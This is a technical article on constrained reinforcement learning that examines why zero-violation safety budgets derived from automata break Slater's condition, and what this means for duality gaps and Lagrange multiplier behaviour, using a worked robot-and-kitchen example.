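# Zero-violation budgets and the failure of Slater's condition for automaton-derived costs

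## From a safety rule to a cost budget of zero

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a second quantity, the cost, within a budget. The usual training method subtracts the cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, from the reward and adjusts the multiplier until the agent stays within the budget. Most proofs that this works assume Slater's condition, which requires that at least one possible behaviour cost strictly less than the budget. Safety rules of the form "never do X after Y" violate this condition. Read literally, such a rule allows no violations, so the budget is zero, and no behaviour can cost less than zero.

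### Policies, rewards and costs

At each step of a reinforcement learning problem, the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The problem is a Markov decision process because the probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and action. A *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, $J_r(\pi)$.

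A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds a cost at every step. With $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected total cost and $d$ for the budget, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

The framework was developed for costs like money and delay. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, list telecommunication routing, hospital admissions and infrastructure maintenance among its uses, drawing on Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph. Some cost is acceptable in problems like these, and the modeller only has to decide how much.

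### The robot and the kitchen

Suppose a robot works in a building with a laboratory, a corridor, a kitchen and a storeroom. It may enter the kitchen any number of times before it picks up a chemical, but must never enter it afterwards. A cost function that depends only on the robot's position and action can't distinguish permitted visits from forbidden ones, because the difference depends on whether the robot has already picked up a chemical.

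A finite automaton supplies the missing memory. It has a fixed set of states and moves between them in response to events, one event per step. This rule needs three:

- *Not carrying*, where the automaton starts. Trips to the kitchen change nothing. A pick-up moves it to *carrying*.
- *Carrying*. Only entry into the kitchen matters here, and it moves the automaton to *violated*.
- *Violated*, the violation state. No event leads out of it.

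(The rule has no exception for a robot that has put the chemical down again, so the automaton has none either. A rule that lapsed on delivery would need an arrow from *carrying* back to *not carrying*.)

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) calls a rule a safety property if every history that breaks it has a *bad prefix*, a finite opening stretch that breaks the rule however the history continues. For the robot, a bad prefix is any finite history that contains a pick-up and, later, an entry into the kitchen. If a finite automaton can recognise all the bad prefixes, the rule is a *regular* safety property. Every safety property in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal notation for words like "always" and "until", is regular. "The robot must eventually return to base" is not a safety property, because the robot might still return however long it has stayed away.

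The next step pairs the environment state with the automaton state to form a *product state*, such as (corridor, carrying). When the robot moves, the environment changes as before, and the automaton then updates according to what is true in the new location. The chance that the next move breaks the rule now depends only on the current product state and the action. This restores the Markov property, and a policy can treat (corridor, carrying) differently from (corridor, not carrying). *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) describes the product as a standard technique from the model checking of probabilistic systems. The product multiplies the number of states by the size of the automaton, which is three here.

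The cost then attaches to the automaton's state, as in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019). The robot incurs a cost of 1 at the step where the automaton first enters the violation state and 0 at every other step.

The robot must take the chemical from the laboratory to the storeroom. To illustrate the later definitions, we use invented rewards of 10 for the short route through the kitchen, 6 for the longer route by the corridor, and 0 for leaving the chemical on its shelf. A policy that always picks up the chemical, then goes through the kitchen with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the corridor, has $J_r = 6 + 4p$ and $J_c = p$.

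### What the expected cost measures

It is no accident that $J_c$ came out as a probability. The total cost of an episode is 1 if the robot breaks the rule at some point and 0 if it doesn't, and the expected value of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1:

$$J_c(\pi) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{the robot ever breaks the rule}).$$

*Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) proves the same identity. Its agent enters a terminal state at the first violation and incurs no further cost, so each run contains at most one violation. The probability that a run contains a violation is therefore the sum of the probabilities of a violation at each step, and that sum is the expected total cost.

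The identity holds only when the cost is incurred once per episode and is not discounted, and practical systems often meet neither condition. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 at *every* step it spends in the violation state. In an episode of 100 steps, a violation at step 20 then adds up to a cost of 81, while a violation at the last step adds only 1. A policy that breaks the rule in one episode out of a hundred, always at step 20, has $J_c = 0.81$. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that the expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one. A limit of $d$ on the expected number is therefore a cautious substitute for the same limit on the probability, but $d$ can no longer be read as the allowed probability of a violation.

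Discounting errs the other way, by giving too little weight to late violations. Many algorithms multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 100 adds about 0.37 to the total cost, and a violation at step 500 adds about 0.007. A robot that was certain to break the rule at step 500 would therefore stay within a budget of 0.01. The agent can reduce its cost by delaying the violation, without becoming any more likely to obey the rule. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this with *eventual discounting*, which assigns the same cost to every violating history, no matter when the violation occurs.

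So a positive budget means something different under each way of charging. A budget of zero doesn't, as the next argument shows.

### Why the budget is zero

Because $J_c$ is a probability, any positive $d$ permits some violations. With $d = 0.01$, the robot may carry the chemical through the kitchen on one delivery in a hundred. An agent that maximises reward will use the whole allowance, since the best policy has $p = 0.01$ and earns 6.04, while a policy that never breaks the rule earns 6. Taken literally, "never" means no violations, so $d = 0$. Quint and colleagues use the term "hard constraints" only for this case. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives each run its own damage budget, whereas a CMDP limits the average over runs, and describes zero as the harshest setting.

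A familiar complaint about CMDPs is that they limit only an average. Goodall and Belardinelli make it: a constraint in expectation does not guarantee that unsafe events never occur. Wachi and colleagues likewise separate constraints on expected cost from constraints that must hold "almost surely", meaning with probability one, and note that the almost-sure kind usually gives more safety and less reward. At $d = 0$ the distinction disappears, provided costs are never negative. Suppose a policy breaks the rule with positive probability. Then there is some step $t$ at which it does so with positive probability $q_t$, and even under discounting that step alone contributes at least $\gamma^t q_t > 0$ to $J_c$. No other step can contribute a negative amount to cancel it. Conversely, a policy that breaks the rule with probability zero never pays. Hence

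$$J_c(\pi) = 0 \iff \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{the robot ever breaks the rule}) = 0,$$

whether the robot pays once or at every step, and with discounting or without.

He, Zhao and Liu (2023) mention in *AutoCost* that a policy that strictly meets a zero limit on expected cost is safe in every state it visits. Castellano and colleagues (2021) use this equivalence to require expected total damage to equal zero, instead of requiring zero damage with probability one. This turns the problem back into an ordinary CMDP, so they can use the classical results about policies that depend only on the current state.

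The equivalence holds for the true expected cost, not for an estimate of it. A policy that breaks the rule once in 10,000 episodes on average has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test episodes without a violation. The equivalence also requires that costs are never negative. Quint and colleagues try a shaped cost that is negative when the agent backs away from a violation. With that cost, the expected total could be zero even if the policy sometimes breaks the rule.

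### The Lagrangian and Slater's condition

The standard way to train on a CMDP folds the constraint into the objective. The *Lagrangian* is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where the *multiplier* $\lambda$ is the price per unit of cost. For a fixed price the constraint is gone. What remains is an ordinary problem with reward $r - \lambda c$ at each step, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it.

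The right price is not known in advance, so training adjusts it. The *dual update* compares the measured cost $\hat J_c$ with the budget and sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\bigr),$$

with step size $\eta$. Cost above the budget raises the price, and cost below it lowers the price, though never under zero. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, run the whole chain in this form. They write driving rules in LTL, compile them into automata, turn violations into non-negative costs, and train a policy with the widely used algorithm PPO while the dual update sets the prices.

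Let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. A policy within the budget has $J_c - d \le 0$, so the price term either adds to its reward or leaves it unchanged. Each price therefore gives an upper bound $g(\lambda)$ on the best reward any policy can earn within the budget. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, call this weak duality, and it holds for every optimisation problem. The lowest value of $g$ is the tightest of these bounds. *Strong duality* means that this bound equals the best constrained reward. Otherwise, the difference between them is the *duality gap*, and no price reproduces the constrained problem exactly.

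With a budget of $d = 0.1$, the robot's problem has no duality gap. For the policies above, the Lagrangian is $6 + 4p - \lambda(p - 0.1)$. (Leaving the chemical on the shelf scores 6 less than the corridor route at every $\lambda$, so it never matters here.) When $\lambda < 4$, the agent does best with $p = 1$, so $g(\lambda) = 10 - 0.9\lambda$. When $\lambda > 4$, it does best with $p = 0$, so $g(\lambda) = 6 + 0.1\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda = 4$, where $g$ reaches its minimum of 6.4, so the correct multiplier is 4. The best policy within the budget has $p = 0.1$ and also earns $6 + 0.4 = 6.4$.

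*Slater's condition* requires at least one *strictly feasible* policy, a policy $\bar\pi$ with $J_c(\bar\pi) < d$. The *Slater margin* is how far that policy's cost is below the budget, $\xi = d - J_c(\bar\pi)$. Under the budget of 0.1, the policy that always takes the corridor is strictly feasible with $\xi = 0.1$.

Theorists get a good deal out of this assumption. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove strong duality for constrained reinforcement learning from bounded rewards and Slater's condition. Chen and colleagues use the condition to show that a finite optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ exists and to say how large it can be. In the present notation, with $J_r^*$ for the best constrained reward, their bound is

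$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J_r^* - J_r(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

For the robot, the bound is $(6.4 - 6)/0.1 = 4$, which is exact. But nobody knows $J_r^*$ before training, and replacing it with the obvious ceiling of 10 loosens the bound to 40. This matters in practice because the paper's algorithm keeps $\lambda$ inside a fixed range, and the bound determines how wide that range should be. Since the bound divides by the margin $\xi$, the guarantee weakens as $\xi$ shrinks, and there is no guarantee at $\xi = 0$.

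Authors rarely worry about the assumption. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls it mild in practice, on the grounds that one usually knows a strictly feasible policy beforehand. Chen and colleagues remark that it holds trivially for many practical problems. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites it as what makes Lagrangian methods effective. For an inventory budget or a limit on waiting times this confidence is reasonable, since one can generally order less stock or admit fewer customers. For a literal safety rule, two lines are enough to show that it is misplaced:

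1. Costs are never negative, so $J_c(\pi) \ge 0$ for every policy $\pi$.
2. A strictly feasible policy would need $J_c(\pi) < d = 0$, so there isn't one.

The argument does not depend on the building, the robot or the rewards. If the kitchen door were bricked up, every policy would obey the rule, even one that moves at random, and Slater's condition would still fail. The failure therefore does not mean that the rule is hard to obey. It also does not prove that a duality gap exists, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary for strong duality.

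### When the rule cannot be kept

A zero budget can also fail because no policy meets it. Suppose each episode starts with the chemical already in the robot's gripper and the robot on a wet slope in the corridor, where it slides through the kitchen door with probability 0.02 whatever its motors do. Even the most careful policy then has $J_c = 0.02$. Setting $d = 0$ makes the problem *infeasible*, so no training method can solve it, with or without a multiplier.

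What decides between the cases is how the budget compares with the lowest expected cost that any policy can reach. A few values, calculated for a dry corridor and for the wet slope:

| Budget | Dry corridor (lowest cost 0) | Wet slope (lowest cost 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| $d = 0$ | Feasible, Slater's condition fails | Infeasible |
| $d = 0.02$ | Slater's condition holds, $\xi = 0.02$ | Feasible, Slater's condition fails |
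| $d = 0.05$ | Slater's condition holds, $\xi = 0.05$ | Slater's condition holds, $\xi = 0.03$ |

Each margin is the largest that any policy can achieve. An infeasible problem also fails Slater's condition, because a policy that can't meet the budget can't go below it. The top left case is peculiar to literal safety rules, because some policies meet the budget exactly but none goes below it.

Infeasibility can be hard to spot because the automaton's state may not reveal it. On the wet slope the automaton is still in *carrying*, and no violation has happened yet. Goodall and Belardinelli make the same point about product states in general: a state without an "unsafe" label may still lead to a violation with a probability that the agent can't reduce to zero. Feasibility also depends on where the episode begins. If the chemical starts on its shelf and the slope lies beyond it, the rule is feasible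 because the robot can leave the chemical there, for a reward of 0. An agent can often satisfy rules of the form "never X after Y" in this way, by never doing Y.

The 2021 paper by Castellano and colleagues also offers a way to test for infeasibility separately from training. For each state and action, they define a minimal budget, the smallest number of violations a run must be allowed for the agent to stay within the limit with probability one. They compute it backwards, taking the worst possible successor and then the best action available there. In the dry corridor, the minimal budget is 0 for the long way round and 1 for the kitchen door. On the wet slope, it is 1 for every action. The calculation depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are, so a slide with probability two in a million makes the rule just as infeasible as one with probability two in a hundred.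 Physical robots nearly always have some fault of that sort, so whether a literal rule counts as feasible may depend mostly on which faults the designer left out of the model.

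## Duality proofs when no policy is strictly feasible

In a constrained reinforcement learning problem with finitely many states and actions, a zero budget creates no duality gap as long as some policy meets it, but the multiplier no longer has an upper limit. With infinitely many actions, there may be no finite multiplier that works, or there may be a duality gap. Papers often present strong duality as a consequence of Slater's condition, which can suggest that a zero budget rules it out. *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) cites Theorem 3.6 of Altman's monograph in this way for finite problems. Chen and colleagues cite the same theorem for the same kind of problem and correctly write that strong duality "always holds".

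### The finite problem as a linear program

A policy affects total reward and total cost only through how often the agent takes each action in each state. The policy's *occupancy measure* records these frequencies:

$$\nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Total reward is then a weighted sum of them, $J_r = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\nu(s,a)$, and total cost is the same sum with $c$ in place of $r$. (For undiscounted episodes of fixed length, the expected number of visits does the same job.)

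Not every table of frequencies is possible, because the agent can only leave states that it has entered. With $\mu_0(s')$ for the probability of starting in state $s'$, the frequencies must satisfy

$$\sum_a \nu(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\nu(s,a)$$

for every $s'$. The left side is the time the agent spends in $s'$, and the right side adds up starts and arrivals. Chen and colleagues take from Altman the fact that makes this useful: every non-negative solution of these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. To recover the policy, divide $\nu(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$.

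The CMDP is now a linear program because the objective, the equations and the budget are all linear in the unknowns $\nu(s,a)$. The problem looks non-convex when written in terms of policies because an early action changes which states come later, which makes these expressions nonlinear in the policy.

The duality theorem for linear programs does not require a strictly feasible point. If a linear program has a feasible point and a finite optimum, its dual has the same optimal value and both problems attain it. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) notes in passing, "Linear programming duality does not depend on the Slater condition." At $d = 0$, a feasible point exists whenever some policy never breaks the rule, and the optimum is finite because the frequencies add up to 1.

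The robot's problem is small enough to solve by hand. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the probabilities that it takes the kitchen route, takes the corridor or leaves the chemical on the shelf, for rewards of 10, 6 and 0. The program is to maximise $10x + 6y$ subject to $x + y + z = 1$ and $x \le d$. Its dual has two unknowns, the multiplier $\lambda$ and a number $v$:

$$\min\ v + \lambda d \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \ge 10 - \lambda,\quad v \ge 6,\quad v \ge 0,\quad \lambda \ge 0.$$

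At $d = 0$ the minimum is 6, which is what the corridor route earns, so this calculation gives a gap of zero. But the term $\lambda d$ has dropped out of the objective, so any $\lambda$ from 4 upwards gives the same answer.

Both facts can be seen by plotting each policy as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis. In a finite problem the points fill a polygon, and every corner belongs to a deterministic policy. Only the points on the vertical axis meet a zero budget. A multiplier $\lambda$ closes the duality gap if no part of the polygon lies above the line with slope $\lambda$ through the highest of those points. Since the polygon has finitely many corners, a large enough $\lambda$ always works, and so does any larger one.

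A small advantage of the zero budget is that some deterministic policy is optimal, because the best permitted point is a corner of the polygon. Under a budget of 0.1, the robot's best policy was random and took the kitchen route with probability 0.1.

### Long-run averages

The usual objective for a system that runs indefinitely is the average reward per step. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) proves strong duality for such problems without Slater's condition. The theorem covers finite problems that are *weakly communicating*, meaning that some policy keeps revisiting every state in one set, and the agent eventually leaves all other states for good under every policy. The only other assumption is that some policy meets the constraint. The theorem establishes both a zero duality gap and a finite optimal multiplier.

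The linear program doesn't carry over directly, because the occupancy measures of stationary policies (those that depend only on the current state) may not fill the whole region that the linear equations describe. Parts of the boundary can be missing, and the remaining set may not be convex. Yu and colleagues show that the corners and the interior are always achievable, then consider two cases. If some interior point strictly satisfies the constraint, moving slightly from the optimum towards that point gives an achievable measure. If no interior point does, the constraint meets the region only along a *face*, a flat piece of its boundary. The best point of a face lies at a corner, and some deterministic policy attains each corner.

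A zero budget with non-negative costs always falls under the second half of the proof, so an optimal policy exists here too. Slater's condition does not guarantee one. Yu and colleagues give a two-state example in which the agent must spend half its time satisfying the constraint in one state and can earn reward only in the other. Each switch wastes a step, so the agent can bring its average reward arbitrarily close to 1/2 by switching less and less often, but no stationary policy reaches 1/2. Slater's condition holds in this example because always staying in the state where the constraint is satisfied is a strictly feasible policy.

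If an automaton-derived cost is incurred only once, when the robot enters the violation state, the average cost over an infinite run is zero whatever the robot does, so the constraint rules nothing out. If the cost is incurred at every step spent in the violation state, the average is informative, but the product is no longer weakly communicating. The robot can never leave the violation state, but a careful robot can avoid it forever, so a run can stay permanently in either part of the product. Such problems are *multichain*, and Yu and colleagues leave open whether duality over stationary policies holds for them. Restarting the robot avoids this problem. If every episode ends by some fixed step and the next begins from the same starting state, all reachable states lead back to the start. The theorem then applies, and any positive chance of a violation per episode gives a positive average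 cost.

### No upper bound on the multiplier

The bound on $\lambda^*$ in terms of the Slater margin has a short derivation. By strong duality, the best constrained reward equals the highest value of the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$. That value is at least what the strictly feasible policy $\bar\pi$ scores:

$$J_r^* = g(\lambda^*) \ \ge\ J_r(\bar\pi) - \lambda^*\bigl(J_c(\bar\pi) - d\bigr) = J_r(\bar\pi) + \lambda^* \xi.$$

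Rearranging gives $\lambda^* \le (J_r^* - J_r(\bar\pi))/\xi$, the form in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2021). This derivation starts from strong duality and then uses the margin $\xi$ to bound $\lambda^*$. Similarly, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) takes duality from the theorem of Yu and colleagues, then adds Slater's condition to bound the multiplier.

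Like Chen and colleagues, Yu and colleagues use the bound to cap the multiplier. With average rewards between 0 and 1, they get $\lambda^* \le 1/\xi$ and set the cap at $2/\xi$. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, work with episodes of $H$ steps, for which the bound is $H/\xi$ and the cap is $2H/\xi$. With episodes of 100 steps and a margin of $\xi = 0.01$, the cap would be 20,000.

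At a zero budget, every feasible policy has $\xi = 0$, so the inequality becomes $J_r^* \ge J_r(\bar\pi)$, which holds for any $\lambda^*$. As the budget $d$ approaches zero, the robot's correct multiplier stays at 4, but the bound available before training, which uses the ceiling of 10 in place of $J_r^*$, grows as $4/d$ and reaches 4,000 at $d = 0.001$.

Ding and Lavaei say that without strict feasibility the multiplier may have no finite upper bound, so in that case they let it take any non-negative value and penalize its size. The lack of a bound can mean either that for every optimal multiplier there is a larger one that is also optimal, or that no finite optimal multiplier exists. Only the first can happen in a finite problem.

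It always does happen at $d = 0$. The function to minimise is

$$g(\lambda) = \max_\pi\ \bigl[J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)\bigr],$$

and since costs are never negative, raising $\lambda$ can't raise it. Once $g$ has reached its minimum it stays there, so every multiplier above an optimal one is optimal too. A Slater margin prevents this. Ying and colleagues point out that, with non-negative rewards, $g(\lambda)$ is at least $\lambda\xi$ and must eventually climb. Under the budget of 0.1 the robot's $g$ climbs as $6 + 0.1\lambda$ beyond $\lambda = 4$, whereas at zero it stays flat at 6, and the dual update has no reason to bring $\lambda$ back down.

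Where does the flat part begin? A multiplier is optimal if no policy beats $J_r^*$ after paying for its violations, that is, if $J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi) \le J_r^*$ for every $\pi$. Solving for $\lambda$ gives the threshold:

$$\lambda_{\min} = \sup_{\pi:\, J_c(\pi) > 0}\ \frac{J_r(\pi) - J_r^*}{J_c(\pi)},$$

or zero if that is negative. It is the largest extra reward per unit of violation that any policy can obtain. In a finite problem it is enough to check the deterministic policies, so the threshold is finite.

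The multiplier needed to close the duality gap can be large. Suppose the safe route earns 0, while a shortcut past the kitchen door earns 1 and breaks the rule with probability $p$. A policy that takes the shortcut with probability $q$ has $J_r = q$ and $J_c = pq$, so the Lagrangian is $q(1 - \lambda p)$ and $g(\lambda) = \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda p)$. The best constrained reward is 0, which $g$ first reaches at $\lambda = 1/p$. This threshold is 100 for $p = 0.01$ and 10,000 for $p = 0.0001$. The smaller probability would arise if the robot broke the rule only after two independent slips, each with probability 0.01.

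So the safer the shortcut, the larger the multiplier needed to keep the robot off it. The robot's response to the multiplier is also all or nothing. At $p = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 9{,}000$, the shortcut still scores $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ against 0 for the safe route, and the robot takes it every time. Capping the multiplier at 1,000 in this example therefore produces the same policy as omitting the rule.

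Overshooting the threshold, however, does no harm in this idealised setting, where the agent finds the best policy for each price. Above the threshold, any policy that maximises the Lagrangian has zero cost and solves the constrained problem. If it had a positive cost, it would score more than $J_r^*$ at the threshold, which is impossible. Positive budgets lack this guarantee. Chen and colleagues warn that a policy may be optimal for the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ and still not solve the CMDP. With $d = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 4$, for instance, the robot's Lagrangian is 6.4 for every $p$ from 0 to 1, so the price alone does not determine that $p$ should be 0.1.

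### Smooth costs and multipliers that never suffice

With a continuous range of actions, the threshold can be infinite even though there is no gap. Let the robot choose the speed $x$, between 0 and 1, at which it carries the chemical past the open kitchen door. It earns $x$ and skids through the door with probability $x^2$. Only $x = 0$ keeps the rule, so the best constrained reward is 0. At price $\lambda$ the robot maximises $x - \lambda x^2$, and the calculation is short: for $\lambda \ge 1/2$ the best speed is

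$$x = \frac{1}{2\lambda}, \qquad \text{with} \qquad g(\lambda) = \frac{1}{4\lambda}.$$

As $\lambda$ grows, $g$ approaches 0, so the duality gap is zero. But at every finite $\lambda$, $g$ is still above 0 and the robot keeps moving. The threshold formula gives the same result, because the extra reward per unit of violation, $x/x^2 = 1/x$, grows without bound as $x$ shrinks.

The remaining probability of violation is $1/(4\lambda^2)$, so a multiplier of 50 reduces it to one in 10,000 and a multiplier of 500 reduces it to one in a million. If a very rare violation is acceptable, this case is easier to handle than the shortcut with $p = 0.0001$, where any multiplier below 10,000 has no effect.

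The cause is general. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of a policy, and let $\theta^*$ be the best setting that keeps the rule. If the cost is a smooth function of $\theta$, and $\theta^*$ lies in the interior of the parameter space, then $J_c(\theta^*) = 0$ is a minimum of the cost, because the cost cannot go below zero. At an interior minimum the gradient of a smooth function vanishes. For $\theta^*$ to maximise the Lagrangian, the gradients have to balance:

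$$\nabla J_r(\theta^*) = \lambda\, \nabla J_c(\theta^*) = 0.$$

If the reward has a nonzero slope at $\theta^*$, no finite $\lambda$ can satisfy this. A small step in the direction of increasing reward raises the reward in proportion to the step but raises the cost only in proportion to its square, so for any finite $\lambda$ some step increases the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. With one parameter, reward slope $a$ and cost curvature $b$, the best step is roughly $a/(\lambda b)$. In the speed problem $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, which again gives $1/(2\lambda)$.

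Having many safe options does not solve the problem. Suppose every speed up to 1/2 is safe, and the chance of a skid at a higher speed $x$ is $(x - \tfrac12)^2$. The best safe speed is 1/2, but the cost has zero slope there, so with multiplier $\lambda$ the robot chooses $\tfrac12 + 1/(2\lambda)$. If the chance of a skid were instead $x - \tfrac12$ above the safe speed, the cost would have a kink at 1/2, and a multiplier of 1 would be enough.

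The finite problem avoids this difficulty because its zero-cost policies lie on the boundary of the set of occupancy measures. In the shortcut problem, the cost $pq$ is zero at $q = 0$. Since $q$ cannot go lower, the cost can have slope $p$ there and still be at its minimum.

Training can reintroduce the trouble even when the actions are finite. Neural-network policies usually choose among actions through a *softmax*, which gives every action a positive probability, and many algorithms add an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness with some weight $\tau$. A softmax policy never gives the kitchen route a probability of exactly zero, so strictly speaking no policy of this form meets the robot's zero budget. With the bonus, and with only the kitchen and corridor routes to choose from, the best probability of the kitchen route at price $\lambda$ works out as

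$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda - 4)/\tau}}.$$

At the old threshold of 4, the robot chooses each option with probability 1/2. With $\tau = 1$, the multiplier must be about 10.9 to bring $p$ down to one in a thousand, and about 17.8 for one in a million. The multiplier now has no finite optimum, but the value needed to reach a given $p$ grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$.

Ying and colleagues, who study policies of this kind, assume both Slater's condition and strong duality. In an appendix, they drop the assumption of strong duality and bound the gap by $\tau \log|A|/(1-\gamma)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. For four actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the bound is about 1.4, while the total reward before the bonus is at most 100.

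### When the gap is real

Suppose now that the building has an endless series of shortcuts, numbered $n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ Each earns 1, and shortcut $n$ breaks the rule with probability $1/n$. Staying put earns 0 and is safe. Every shortcut carries some risk, so the best constrained reward is 0. With multiplier $\lambda$, shortcut $n$ scores $1 - \lambda/n$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. For example, when $\lambda = 10{,}000$, shortcut 1,000,000 scores 0.99. Hence $g(\lambda) = 1$ for every $\lambda$, and the duality gap is 1.

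A calculation shows what separates this from the speed problem. Write $J_r^*(\varepsilon)$ for the best reward under a budget of $\varepsilon$, and suppose that rewards are bounded. Policies with cost at most $\varepsilon$ score at most $J_r^*(\varepsilon)$ at any price, while a high enough price makes all the others unattractive. The lowest value of $g$ is therefore no more than $J_r^*(\varepsilon)$, for every positive $\varepsilon$. It is also no less than the limit, since at a fixed price a policy with tiny cost pays next to nothing. So

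$$\min_\lambda\text{-bound} \;=\; \inf_{\lambda \ge 0} g(\lambda) \;=\; \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0^+} J_r^*(\varepsilon),$$

and the duality gap at a zero budget is exactly the jump in reward between no allowance and an arbitrarily small one. For speeds, $J_r^*(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which falls smoothly to 0. For the endless shortcuts it is 1 at every positive budget and 0 at zero. The argument nowhere requires convexity, so it also covers restricted classes of policies, provided at least one policy in the class keeps the rule.

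The theorem of Paternain and colleagues deals with continuous states and actions, where jumps of this kind are possible. They use the convexity of the set of occupancy measures to prove that the best reward is a concave function of the constraint level. A concave function is continuous in the interior of the range where it is finite, but it may jump at the edge. Slater's condition ensures that the budget lies in the interior. With non-negative costs, $d = 0$ is at the edge, because no policy meets a negative budget.

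The condition can't be deleted from their theorem without a replacement. They also assume bounded rewards and compact sets of states and actions, but the example with infinitely many shortcuts satisfies both assumptions and still has a gap. If we label shortcut $n$ as $1/n$ and staying put as 0, the actions form a closed, bounded set. The gap arises because reward drops from 1 to 0 at the limiting action. For a single decision like this one, a compact set of actions with continuous reward and cost would exclude the gap, since the limit of ever safer shortcuts would be an available action that earns 1 at no risk.

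Later work tends to keep the assumption, sometimes with good reason. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) assumes Slater's condition to apply Paternain and colleagues' theorem to risk-adjusted rewards. *Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes with Finite-horizon Expected Total Cost Criteria* (2014) imposes it to get strong duality between two linear programs. Finite linear programs don't need the condition for strong duality, but these programs have infinitely many unknowns, and the finite theorem doesn't automatically extend to them. For countably many states, Chen and colleagues give a different sufficient condition, which is that all per-step costs, including the objective written as a cost, have a common lower bound.

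Paternain and colleagues show that if a neural network matches every policy to within $\varepsilon$, its occupancy measure is off by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and they conclude that the loss from using networks can be made arbitrarily small. A Slater margin can absorb an error of that size, but a zero budget leaves no margin, so the policy is infeasible if any of the error falls on a violating action.

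In practice, a real gap is hard to distinguish from a very high threshold. If we keep only the first $N$ shortcuts, the problem is finite again, the gap closes, and the threshold is $N$. With a million shortcuts, the correct multiplier is a million. A training run whose multiplier stops at 10,000 would send the robot down the last and safest shortcut every time, as if the gap were still there.

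## Calculations of how the multiplier behaves during training

At a zero budget, the dual update can only raise the multiplier or leave it unchanged. For a shortcut that earns a reward of 1 and breaks the rule with probability $p$, any $\lambda$ above $1/p$ makes the expected penalty exceed the reward, but the multiplier has to reach that value while the policy is still learning. The calculations below track $\lambda$ in this example, first with exact costs and then with costs estimated from batches of episodes.

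### A running total of violations

With $d = 0$ and costs that are never negative, the clipping at zero in the dual update has no effect, and the update becomes $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta \hat J_c$. After $k$ updates,

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_0 + \eta \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \hat J_{c,i}.$$

The multiplier can therefore never decrease. It adds up all the cost measured since training began, so a violation by an early policy counts as much as one by the current policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier falling when a policy is safely conservative, but that can't happen here.

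Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, found that the multiplier never decreased in StarCraft battles with a limit of zero casualties. In a battle between two teams of eight marines, it reached 0.54 after 100,000 interactions. Each unit of cost added $4 \times 10^{-5}$ to the multiplier, so by our arithmetic 0.54 corresponds to about 13,500 units of cost. When they ran the same update on a simulated running robot with a limit of 25, the multiplier rose to 0.64 while cost was above the limit, then fell and settled.

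$\lambda$ can oscillate only if it can also fall. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the dual update as integral control because it responds to accumulated error. In its experiments on a four-legged robot with cost limits between 50 and 200, the cost and multiplier oscillated, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind. At $d = 0$, $\lambda$ can't fall under this update, although the policy can still fluctuate. Lowering $\lambda$ requires a positive budget, a decay term or a controller such as PID.

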